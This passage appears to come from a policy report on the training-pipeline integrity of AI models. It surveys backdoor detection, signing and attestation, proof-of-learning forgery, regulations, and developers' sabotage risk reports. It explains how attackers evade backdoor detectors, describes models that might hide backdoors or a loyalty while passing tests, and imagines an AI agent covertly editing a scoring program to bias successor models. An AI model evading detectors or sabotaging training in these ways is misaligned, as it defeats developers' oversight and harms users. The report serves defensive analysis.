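*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, defines what access a defender has and tests a range of methods against backdoors that differ in purpose and in how they were inserted. Some methods could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A flag alone may be enough for a customer who can choose another model, but a developer who has spent months training one will want to know what the backdoor does. Without that knowledge, the developer has no easy way to tell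 a real backdoor from a false alarm.

### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

Like a data filter's catch rate, a published detection rate is an average, so it can be high even when the detector misses most models compromised by one particular method. For example, a detector could catch 95% of the models compromised by each of nine methods but only 10% of those compromised by a tenth. It would score 86.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but an attacker who used the tenth method would face only a 10% chance of detection.

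If a scanner is public, a dishonest supplier can also run it on several backdoored models and release one that passes. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 models with fixed outputs. If those misses were random, a supplier would need about eight attempts on average to produce a model that passes. If they had a common cause, the supplier could find it and then succeed nearly every time.

More determined attackers can train a model to evade detection. For instance, they might make its activations on triggered prompts match those of a clean model, which removes the signal that a probe would detect. The ICML benchmark includes a backdoor designed to escape detection, and most tests would be more informative if they also included one. TrojAI kept its test models secret, but each round came with labelled training examples, which a real attacker would not supply.

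CodeTracer's designers tested it against two attacks aimed at the tool itself. One padded the malicious code to hide it from the search, and the other added comments to mislead the language model that judged it. The miss rate stayed at a few percent. This is better evidence than a test on standard attacks alone. However, the designers chose both attacks, and a motivated outsider with time might find one that works better.

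A developer can make it harder for an attacker to rehearse against its tests by keeping some tests private and changing them often. This helps most against outside suppliers, since an employee may know the tests or be able to run them. The published detection rate is a reasonable starting estimate for an attacker who copies a published method without checking the result, provided the model is similar in size and type to those in the study. It is closer to an upper limit for a capable attacker who can study the detector, and the true rate could be near zero.

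## What build records and signatures can prove

A capable attacker can adapt a backdoor until it passes the tests, but altering a file without contradicting its build records is a separate problem. Hashes and signatures cannot show that a file was sound when someone recorded it, so an assessor needs to know which build steps the records cover.

### One checkpoint from training to release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model with 32 billion weights, and the training job saves the final checkpoint. Over the next month, other teams test, convert and publish the checkpoint. Meanwhile, someone with access to the storage wants to swap in a backdoored copy.

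As soon as the training job saves the checkpoint, software calculates a hash of each file and lists the hashes of the weights, settings and chat template in a document called a manifest. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Any team can therefore detect a swapped file later by recalculating the hashes and comparing them with the manifest, unless the attacker can edit the manifest too.

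To prevent that, the developer signs the manifest with a private key. An attacker can write a new manifest for the backdoored files but cannot produce a valid signature for it without the key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as early as possible. If the developer signs only at publication, an insider could alter the checkpoint during the month in between, and the signature would cover the altered version.

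The signature shows who vouched for the files, but not how they were made. An insider might get the signing service to sign the wrong checkpoint, perhaps one from a side experiment that used different data. An attestation is a signed statement that a build step took specific inputs and produced a specific output. The training step's attestation lists the hashes of the code, the data manifest, the starting checkpoint and the finished files. The conversion team's attestation then lists those finished files as its input. An auditor can trace these attestations back from the released model and find the step whose inputs or output don't match what was expected.

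An attestation is useful only if it describes what the job actually read. If the software just copies the dataset's name from the settings, someone who edits the list of data paths, as in the Olmo experiment, will get a false attestation with a valid signature.

The attacker might also steal the private key. A public log of signatures, in which nobody can change or delete old entries unnoticed, makes this harder to hide. The log's software hashes the entries and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash covers the whole list, so altering an old entry would change the final hash. If customers accept only signatures that appear in the log, the attacker has to record theirs publicly, and the developer can watch for entries it did not make. The weights stay secret because the log needs only their hashes. Sigstore, a signing service with such a log, also reduces the risk of theft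 by replacing long-lived keys with short-lived certificates. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool that signs models with this service.

| Substitution | What exposes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights altered in storage | Hash | The attacker cannot edit the manifest |
| Files and manifest both replaced | Signature | The attacker does not have the private key |
| Wrong checkpoint, signed by the right developer | Attestation | Someone compares the inputs with the approved ones |
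| Backdoored files signed with a stolen key | Public log | The developer watches the log |
| Weights altered before the first hash | None of these | |
| Poisoned documents in the approved dataset | None of these | |

The coalition advises customers to verify a model just before loading it, because someone could alter the files after the download.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

According to Google (2025), signing is meant to let users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. A model that was poisoned before it was signed can still pass this check.

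Suppose an outsider publishes 250 poisoned documents, a crawler collects them, and they pass the filter. The developer hashes the dataset with the documents in it. The training job reads exactly that dataset, and the model learns the backdoor. The attestation is true, the signature is valid, and the log entry is in order. The customer repeats every check and finds no mismatch, because nobody substituted anything after the developer approved the data. The same would happen with a backdoored base model or tampered training code that a reviewer had approved.

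The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing a model completely eliminates the risk of a hosting site altering it. This is fair if customers verify the signature and know whose signature to expect, but signing only protects the model during delivery. An assessor can therefore lower the estimated likelihood that the model was swapped after signing to almost zero, while leaving the estimate for poisoned data unchanged.

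Records become more useful against poisoned data once someone has found the poisoning. A developer with complete data manifests can list every model trained on data from a compromised website, instead of treating all its models as suspect. Google (2023) similarly argued that when training software has a flaw, records would show which models need retraining. If a signed claim turns out to be false, the signature also shows who made it, which should discourage employees and suppliers with something to lose from making false claims.

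### Standards and how widely people use them

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades how well a build resists tampering. Its build levels concern provenance, the record of where something came from and what was done to it. At Level 1, the record exists but is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it, which prevents tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing each other and to keep the signing key away from user-controlled build steps. According to SLSA, forging a Level 3 record is beyond the capabilities of most adversaries.

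A training run could in principle count as a build, but Level 3 would be a big change for a team whose researchers log in to the cluster and adjust jobs as they run. The level also applies only to the build, not its inputs, so a fine-tuned model could reach Level 3 even if nobody knew how its supplier had built the base model. SLSA explicitly excludes code quality and producers who intend harm. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November, added a separate track for how people write and review source code. Tracks for dependencies and the build environment were still in development.

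The most developed standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that covers all of a model's files together, so changing a chat template breaks the signature, just as changing the weights does. The format works with any type of model file and several kinds of key. It can hold extra information, but fields for training data and hardware had yet to be added when the paper was written.

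NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signatures don't verify any earlier step. The foundation has also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically when people upload them. Authors don't have to do anything extra, but these signatures cover even less of the build. OpenSSF quotes Mihai Maruseac of Google as recommending that developers "sign the model when you train it", but neither arrangement does this. OpenSSF also points out that open sites provide no indication that an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

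Training software has its own records. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, in which a build service releases a package without a long-lived password that someone could steal. Files released this way made up just over 20% of uploads in the previous year. Trusted publishing would not stop an intruder who can change the release process, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

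A bill of materials for a model would list its ingredients, including the base model, datasets and libraries, while provenance describes how the developer combined them. In its supply-chain guidance, the Coalition for Secure AI asks for a data manifest that lists each source's version, origin, hashes and token counts, and every transformation the developer applied. C2PA, a standard for detecting tampering with photographs and video, can serve a similar purpose. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers datasets, software and models.

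Few public models come close to this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named any training dataset. Some models have no base model to name. Most of the collection is also obscure (only 7.7% had received a "like"), so the figures may be higher for models that people use. But these tags provide much less information than a bill of materials, because model authors fill them in themselves and a dataset's name without a hash does not identify which version they used.

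### When people run a different file from the one the developer signed

Many people run quantised copies made by third parties. A third party can sign its own file, but the signature would be just as valid on a backdoored copy. Someone still has to repeat the conversion to show that the copy is faithful.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the format has no field for the build environment (the compiler, processor type and rounding settings). The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories, so the missing records were often the main obstacle to repeating the conversion.

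The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files on one type of processor and five of eight on another. The missing details were the precision used to store each part of the model and whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which changes the rounding. A single non-default compiler setting made the output identical on all the machines they tested and worsened perplexity by only 0.06%.

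Exact matching matters because an attacker can hide changes within the tolerance of a looser comparison. Liu and Tsai used a statistical test to separate harmless rounding differences from tampering, but it missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match can't rule out a backdoor in the original weights that only appears after quantisation, because an honest conversion will reproduce it.

### Checking a run while the weights change

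A hash is easy to use on a finished file because the file should never change again. During training, every update changes the weights, and nobody knows in advance what the correct values will be. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this lack of a stable reference is why integrity is much harder to verify during training than afterwards.

If the training job hashes and signs each checkpoint and checks the hash before resuming, nobody can swap the file in storage unnoticed. However, an employee or a compromised library could still alter the weights in memory between checkpoints.

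Most developers already keep one record of those intervals, the loss curve, which plots the loss over training. A sudden jump may reveal corrupted data or a badly damaged checkpoint. A normal curve does little to rule out a careful attack, because a few hundred corrupted documents among billions hardly affect the average loss. An attacker could also alter the loss code so that it logs the ordinary loss while the model trains on a different one.

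A more informative log would let someone repeat part of the run. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might contain for every update, including the weights before and after, the training batch, the random seeds and the optimiser's internal values. They expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. A rough calculation for Olmo 3 supports this expectation, but only for the weights. If each update used eight million tokens, training on 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 690,000 updates. One copy of the weights takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy after every update would take about 44 petabytes.

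| What the developer keeps | Approximate storage |
|---|---|
| All weights after every update | 44 petabytes |
| All weights after every 1,000 updates | 44 terabytes |
| A 32-byte hash after every update | 22 megabytes |

Saving the optimiser's values, which the developer needs to resume a run exactly, would make the first two figures several times larger. A record of the order in which the model read the training passages would probably fit in a few gigabytes. A developer could therefore keep a complete log of data and seeds and save a checkpoint every thousand updates, or about every hour and a half.

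An auditor could then start from one checkpoint, repeat the next thousand updates and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This would reveal a change that the recorded data and code do not explain. If an attacker tampered with a tenth of these thousand-update intervals, repeating 29 at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating 69 of the 690 intervals would take about a tenth of the run's computation, but would have only a 10% chance of including the altered interval if the attacker tampered with just one.

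Repeated training will rarely match the original exactly, because of rounding. Deterministic training would solve this, and Banerjee and Aarne call it a promising direction that needs more research. Similar work has succeeded in ordinary software, where, according to Liu and Tsai, a decade of engineering made more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system exactly reproducible.

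### Proof-of-learning and its attacks

Until training can be repeated exactly, an auditor who reruns it has to accept results that are close enough to the originals. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) formalizes this idea. The developer logs checkpoints and the batches used between them. A verifier recomputes checkpoints from the log and accepts the proof if each one is within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint.

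Proof-of-learning was designed to establish who had trained a model. A thief who stole the weights would also need a convincing training log, and Jia and colleagues argued that faking one would take at least as much computation as training. Later attacks undermined this argument. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents ways to fake logs that work under different verification settings and take a fraction of the computation earlier fakes needed. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

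For integrity, a log that lists the wrong data would be more troubling. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successfully forged log can show the same final model resulting from different batches of training data. The real and forged logs would then conflict on whether the model learned from certain examples. A dishonest supplier could use a forged log to give a poisoned model a clean-looking training history.

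A verifier who uses the same hardware can make this harder by setting the permitted distance close to the normal rounding error, which leaves less room for a substitute batch. The developer can also publish the hash of each checkpoint and batch list as training proceeds, so nobody can invent the history afterwards. Neither measure helps if the real batches contained poison that no one recognised. A single distance for the whole model could miss a large change to a few neurons, so the verifier should also check the largest individual differences.

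Protected hardware offers a way to verify training without repeating it. Some processors can run a program in an area that the machine's owner cannot alter, then sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Such statements could cover the training between checkpoints without the developer having to show an auditor the weights. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's design, and a run on 1,000 processors would also need protected connections between them. The signed statement would identify the training data but would not show whether it was poisoned. The Coalition for Secure AI describes signing inside protected hardware as still an area for research.

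### Safeguards for data and people

Signatures cannot show that data was sound when the developer approved it, so other safeguards have to protect the approval itself. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing a file after it is saved. A developer who corrects a dataset has to save a new version, and the old one remains available for an investigation. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in separate locations and re-hashing the data regularly. These measures work well against an employee who edits approved data, but they also preserve any poison the data contained when it was approved.

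Two-person approval prevents any one person from changing a dataset, a filter or a released model alone. It is strongest when the second person understands the change and has a separate account on a separate machine. It offers little protection when one intruder controls both accounts, as happened at LiteLLM in October, or when the same AI model writes and approves the change.

Banerjee and Aarne call it canary testing when a filter is checked with planted samples. By the 3/n rule, if a filter catches all of 300 independent samples, its miss rate for that kind of sample is probably below 1%. The samples should be harmless imitations of poison and should enter with the ordinary documents, so that altered filter code cannot recognise them by their source. Someone outside the filter team should choose the samples and keep a list of their hashes, so that the test stays secret and any samples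 that get through can be removed.

Separation of duties divides the work so that one person cannot both make a harmful change and hide it. A developer might let one team run training, another run the tests and a third hold the signing keys. Banerjee and Aarne suggest also dividing the data filters among teams, so that no insider knows the whole system. They acknowledge that this may produce worse filters and concentrate power in the few people who still see everything. An assessor should probably give more credit for separate permissions than for secrecy between colleagues, because permissions limit even an insider who learns how the filters work.

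### Whether these measures slow development

The available measurements suggest that hashing adds little computing time, though researchers who have to wait for signatures and approvals may still fall behind competitors who don't. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a model with 1.6 billion weights took 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash. At that rate, a 32-billion-weight model would take almost nine minutes to hash, which a developer could fit between checkpoints an hour and a half apart. Hashing files in parallel would shorten this, and *Sentry*'s own method, which uses graphics processors, was up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method for models.

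Repeating parts of a run costs far more, and the effect on staff time is less certain. NVIDIA describes adding signatures to its publishing process as seamless, but it is describing its own project, and its account covers only the last step. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a practitioner's presentation, warns that missing attestations and failed signature checks cause problems immediately, and that delays are most disruptive where programmers constantly rebuild their code. Its suggestions include signing in the background and introducing the system one team at a time. Banerjee and Aarne also expect many of their measures to reduce productivity significantly, but they give no figure.

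The objection is therefore a weak reason not to hash and sign checkpoints, but a stronger reason not to require two approvals for every experiment. SLSA sets no requirements for development and test builds. A developer could similarly let researchers experiment freely and apply strict controls to runs that may lead to a release. If a dataset or checkpoint from an experiment later enters one of those runs, the developer should rebuild it under the strict controls or treat it like a download from an outside supplier.

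## What laws, guidance and published risk reports ask for

None of the laws discussed below requires a developer to sign its checkpoints or repeat part of a training run. Most official texts on build integrity are voluntary lists of safeguards, and the few binding ones largely let the developer decide how much protection is enough. A text might call for an estimate of how likely an attack is, for particular controls, or for evidence that the controls work. An organisation can have every control on a list without knowing how well any of them works.

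### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems perform. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, or on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning.

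These terms cover crawled pages, purchased datasets and downloaded base models. Article 15 does not name training code, libraries, random seeds, evaluation or conversion. Its general duty probably extends to some of these, since a malicious library exploits a weakness in the developer's systems, but the text is ambiguous. It is also unclear whether the article covers insiders. An employee who alters a dataset with their own login, or a chief executive who orders a hidden loyalty to be trained into a model, is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

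Article 15 also requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, which a backdoor can leave unchanged, but it sets no comparable measure of resistance to poisoning. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the provisions and interpret them as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. That interpretation does not clearly cover a backdoor that disrupts nothing until its trigger appears.

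Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate and evaluate risks. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It does not prescribe a way to calculate the probability of tampering or set an acceptable level.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons are delays in technical standards and national supervision. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring system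 built on a poisoned model without Article 15 ever applying to it. Whether retraining the model would trigger the requirements depends on whether regulators treat a retrained checkpoint as a significant change in design.

The Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can order a company to retain documents and provide access to a system, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers would let it ask for build records, but they wouldn't help if the company never made any.

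### Rules for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Article 55 requires developers of these higher-risk models to assess and reduce such risks and to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026.

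The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares developers' safety policies with the code, summarises the code's security commitment as protection for models and infrastructure throughout their life cycle. The commitment mainly covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, which are confidentiality problems.

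According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories to the code have to specify which attackers their defences should stop, prevent unauthorised copying of the weights, limit who can enter data centres, and run background checks on certain employees and contractors. These measures also protect integrity to some extent, because an attacker needs access to the stored weights to alter them. But guarding the weights does not protect against poisoned documents that a crawler has already collected. The code's insider measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, and they treat sabotage by a model as an insider threat.

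The code is more explicit about likelihood than most of the other texts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that before a release or major update, developers must estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and repeat the process with further safeguards until it is. These estimates are for harms such as a model escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. A compromised build could cause either, so an assessor has to work out how much it adds to the estimate.

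California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, addresses altered weights more directly. It requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with this law and the EU code. A published description makes it easier to hold a company to its promises, but does not show that the protection works. The law also focuses on the weights, so a developer could describe excellent storage controls without mentioning who can edit the training data.

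Its incident reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers have to report unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it results in death or injury, so a company that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt would not have to report it under that rule.

### NIST's taxonomy and development profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two voluntary documents that many other texts rely on. The first, AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack happens. One of these capabilities is control of source code, including third-party libraries and random-number generators, so the taxonomy covers failure points that Article 15 does not name. It describes defences and their limits, but does not call for estimates of likelihood or proof that a control works.

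NIST's taxonomy classes poisoning that makes a model generally worse as an attack on availability, whereas this report's definition counts it as a loss of integrity. The taxonomy also covers only deliberate attacks. Newer guidance that matches risks to NIST's codes has no code for low-quality data, because nobody intended the harm. A checklist built only from the codes would miss accidental corruption, such as test data leaking into the training data.

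The second document, SP 800-218A, applies NIST's advice on secure software development to generative AI. It covers data, code, weights and settings, which is more of the build than most of the other texts cover. It recommends that developers check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it, record where it came from, and note which data has no known origin. Noting the data of unknown origin is especially useful to an assessor, because a developer that lists only its well-documented sources can make its records look complete.

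SP 800-218A prioritises its recommendations and says organisations should adapt them to their own risks. The software framework it extends also asks for records that organisations carried out the practices. These records can show that an organisation scanned every dataset for poisoning, but not how well the scan works.

### Guidance from security agencies

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) released a joint information sheet on AI data security. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), describes three areas of risk and ten recommendations, mainly for government agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure. The three areas are the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. The advice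 includes using hashes, signatures and records of origin. The information sheet covers the expired-domain and Wikipedia-snapshot attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in experiments, but it does not cover the rest of the pipeline in similar detail.

A broader guide, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), followed in March 2026. To produce it, the Centre revised an earlier Australian publication with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA. TechInformed reports that the NSA also posted the guide as its own information sheet. Because the NSA is part of the US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, the guide is the closest thing to the department's own public guidance on the AI supply chain. It is advisory, so organisations decide which measures to adopt.

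The full text, which New Zealand's NCSC-NZ also publishes, covers data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. For each kind of risk, it gives a question to ask, such as how a developer knows that nobody has tampered with its training data. The March revision added advice to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and test it before use, and to check regularly that a model performs as expected. The guide warns that these performance checks are useless if someone has also poisoned the reference data. It also says that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before publication.

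Some of its other advice is more optimistic than the evidence supports:

| Advice | Where it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train several models on different data and compare them | Faults that affect many answers | A backdoor shows no difference until someone uses the trigger |
| Rebuild a model from its components and compare checksums | Software and file conversion | Large training runs rarely produce identical weights |
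| Fine-tune, prune or compress a model | Malware hidden in the file, and some backdoors | A backdoor can survive, and performance may suffer |
| Prefer models that explain their reasoning | Ordinary mistakes | Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors while reasoning in writing |

The joint guide also claims that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, and that a 2025 study found several organisations had been victims. The guide does not identify the victims, the methods or the affected models. Intelligence agencies may well know of cases they cannot publish, so the claim is some evidence that attempts happen. But poisoning a dataset may not change the finished model, and the claim does not help an assessor estimate how often attempts succeed.

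*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* requires the U.S. Department of Defense to develop and implement an AI security policy within 180 days of the act's passage. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and model files that run malicious code. An older department guide on managing AI cybersecurity risk describes its contents as tailoring guidance and best practices. It lets each part of the department choose its own approach within existing instructions, but ties the work to the security assessment and authorisation of each system. This gives an assessor more influence than a voluntary checklist does, because someone has to accept the remaining risk before the system can operate.

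### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK government wrote its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) partly as the basis for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published the resulting specification in April 2025 and later turned it into a European standard. The standard sets 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it, and doing so does not by itself create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act.

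The UK government's code assumes that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if they discover it at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained the data. They should record at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the collection date. With the date, a developer can check whether its crawler visited a compromised website before or after the attack. The code also asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, and anyone who plans to use a released model to rerun its evaluations.

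The code and the standard also call for a threat analysis that includes data poisoning, and for security testing before release, preferably by independent testers. These provide more evidence than a simple list of controls would, but neither document sets a failure rate that the tests should be able to rule out.

### What developers publish about their own builds

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the most relevant documents from a developer. In them, "sabotage" means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, including subversion. The first report, a 2025 pilot, covered Claude Opus 4. The report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers how a model working inside the company could poison the training data of later models or hide backdoors in code. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible.

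The argument is that tests found no sign that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, that its ability to carry out a long plan unnoticed was limited, and that monitoring and human review would catch some attempts. This is more useful than a list of controls because a reader can dispute each claim separately. The strongest objection is to the first claim, since a model with a hidden loyalty might behave well in the same tests. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard if a related model does it, because the two models may share a fault.

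METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot and agreed with its overall conclusion, but not with every part of the argument. Such a review can reveal weak reasoning and missing evidence, but it is not an inspection of the build, in which an outsider would trace the training data, rerun some of the filters or compare stored checkpoints with signed records.

These reports are about whether the model has developed bad goals and acts on them. An assessment of build integrity also has to cover whether an outsider poisoned the data, a supplier tampered with a base model or an employee changed the weights. Some of the same safeguards apply, but a low risk estimate for one threat is not enough to show that the others are low too. For example, a person could deliberately install a hidden loyalty even if training is unlikely to produce one by chance.

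Developers could bring these arguments together in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. A safety case for training would have to connect the claim that nobody compromised the model to evidence about each step of the build. This would expose gaps that a list of controls can hide, such as missing evidence that the training data was clean when the checkpoints were signed.

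A safety case can still give false confidence if the people who write it choose which doubts to include. Outside reviewers should be able to add objections and ask for new tests. They also need to see evidence that the developer may not want to publish, such as its list of data sources or the catch rates of its filters.

### Where the texts leave gaps

The table compares the official texts. "Evidence" means evidence that a safeguard works, not just a record that it exists.

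| Text | Binding? | Main failure points covered | Likelihood estimate? | Evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Training data and pre-trained components | Yes, for risk in general | Testing, but no standard for poisoning |
| EU code of practice | No, but related legal duties are | Stored weights, infrastructure, insiders, some data checks | Yes, for systemic risks | Security reviews and tests |
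| California's act | Yes, for the largest developers | Unreleased weights | Assessment of catastrophic risk, not of tampering alone | Mainly published descriptions |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | Data, models and source code | No | No |
| NIST SP 800-218A | No | Data, code, weights and settings | Not as a number | Records of practices and some testing |
| May 2025 data sheet | No | Data | Not as a number | Little |
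| March 2026 joint guide | No | Data, models, software, hardware and services | Not as a number | Performance tests, with no required result |
| British code and ETSI standard | No | Data, models, software and infrastructure | Threat analysis, not a number | Security testing, with no required detection rate |

Developers are not required to give a number for likelihood, which is understandable. Nobody knows how often attackers try to alter models, and a rule that demanded a precise probability would mostly produce invented ones. Regulators could, however, ask for test results now. A developer can run canary tests on its filters, or ask an outside team to hide a change in a training script and see whether reviewers find it.

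The texts are also least helpful on some of the newest failure points. Suppose an AI agent with permission to edit training code changes the program that scores a model's answers, so that the next model learns to favour a particular company. Article 15 mentions neither the scoring program nor the agent. The EU code treats models as possible insiders but concentrates on protecting the weights, which the agent never touches. SP 800-218A recommends restricting access to code, but this agent has legitimate access. The joint guide recommends giving software only the permissions it needs, which would help if the agent did not need to edit the scoring program. Anthropic's risk reports come closest to covering this case, but only if the agent acts on its own goals. If the agent instead followed an instruction that an outsider had planted in a web page, the damage would be the same, but the developer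 would need a separate argument to cover it.

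## How to put build integrity into a risk assessment

A test shows how a model behaved on the inputs an evaluator tried. To predict how the model will behave in use, the evaluator also has to assume that the developer built it as described, with no hidden behaviour that the tests would miss. Most test results come without any statement of that assumption, which amounts to treating it as certain. An assessor can instead write it down and give it a probability:

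P(harm) = P(intact) × P(harm | intact) + P(compromised) × P(harm | compromised)

The vertical bar means "given that", and P(intact) and P(compromised) add up to 1.

Ordinary tests mainly help to estimate P(harm | intact). *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports experiments in which agents with backdoors completed their normal tasks as successfully as clean ones, so their scores did not reveal the backdoors. More testing of this kind can bring P(harm | intact) close to zero without changing the term for a compromised model. If a model has a 1% chance of being compromised and a compromised model has a 10% chance of causing harm, the total probability of harm is at least 0.1%, however well the model performs on these tests.

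The assessment has seven steps: list the failure points, judge who might attack them, estimate the chance that a change gets into the finished model, credit the safeguards supported by evidence, judge the consequences, record the uncertainty, and decide what would justify reopening the assessment.

### Failure points and attackers

The list of failure points should cover every input, tool and file, along with the people and programs that can change them. Smith and Ingram divide an AI system into models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware, and checking the list against these categories can reveal gaps. They also point out that attacks using ordinary access to a computer system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, so the list should also include cloud accounts, storage permissions and release scripts.

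Banerjee and Aarne prioritise poisoned data over direct changes to the weights, because deleting weights or adding noise to them leaves obvious traces. This is true of crude changes, but Microsoft's Lazarus edits had little effect on ordinary behaviour, so an assessor who adopts these priorities should also prioritise careful weight editing.

For each failure point, the assessor asks who would want to use it and who could reach it. Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers in words, without giving probabilities:

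| Attacker | Their judgement | Likely route | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Most likely | Network intrusion, recruited employees, suppliers | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Their own access to data and training machines | Prosecution |
| Terrorist organisations | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed | Poisoned public data | Small budgets, limited skills, retaliation |
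| Misaligned AI agents | Probably not capable yet, but perhaps soon | Access they have for coding or research | Retraining or shutdown |
| Criminals | Not a leading threat | None given | Little profit for the effort |

The ranking is for the most capable models and reflects the concerns of the US government. A small firm that fine-tunes a model for its own use is an unlikely target for a foreign state. But the base model it uses may be a good target, because a state that compromised a popular base model would reach every firm that built on it.

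The last column deserves some scepticism, because most of these deterrents work only if someone discovers the attack. An employee who expects a backdoor to stay hidden has less reason to fear prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne add that, as far as they know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

Banerjee and Aarne's view of criminals is the easiest part of their argument to test. They argue that tampering with a model takes too much skill and pays less than ransomware or data theft. In a footnote, they consider one exception, in which someone biases the models that investment funds use, buys the favoured shares first and sells them after the price rises. They doubt this would be worth the trouble, since the effect on trading is hard to predict and regulators watch for unusual trades.

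A much simpler fraud has already made money. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a script to buy cryptocurrency. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fraudulent site, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. The fraudsters had spread documentation for the site across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other places where programmers look for help.

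Chen and colleagues then used language models to write programming requests based on known scam pages. Four models released in 2024 included a malicious address in 4.24% of their answers on average. Seven newer models did so in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases, but the team tested them on 1,377 requests chosen because all four earlier models had failed on them. Neither result measures how often an ordinary programmer would receive a malicious address.

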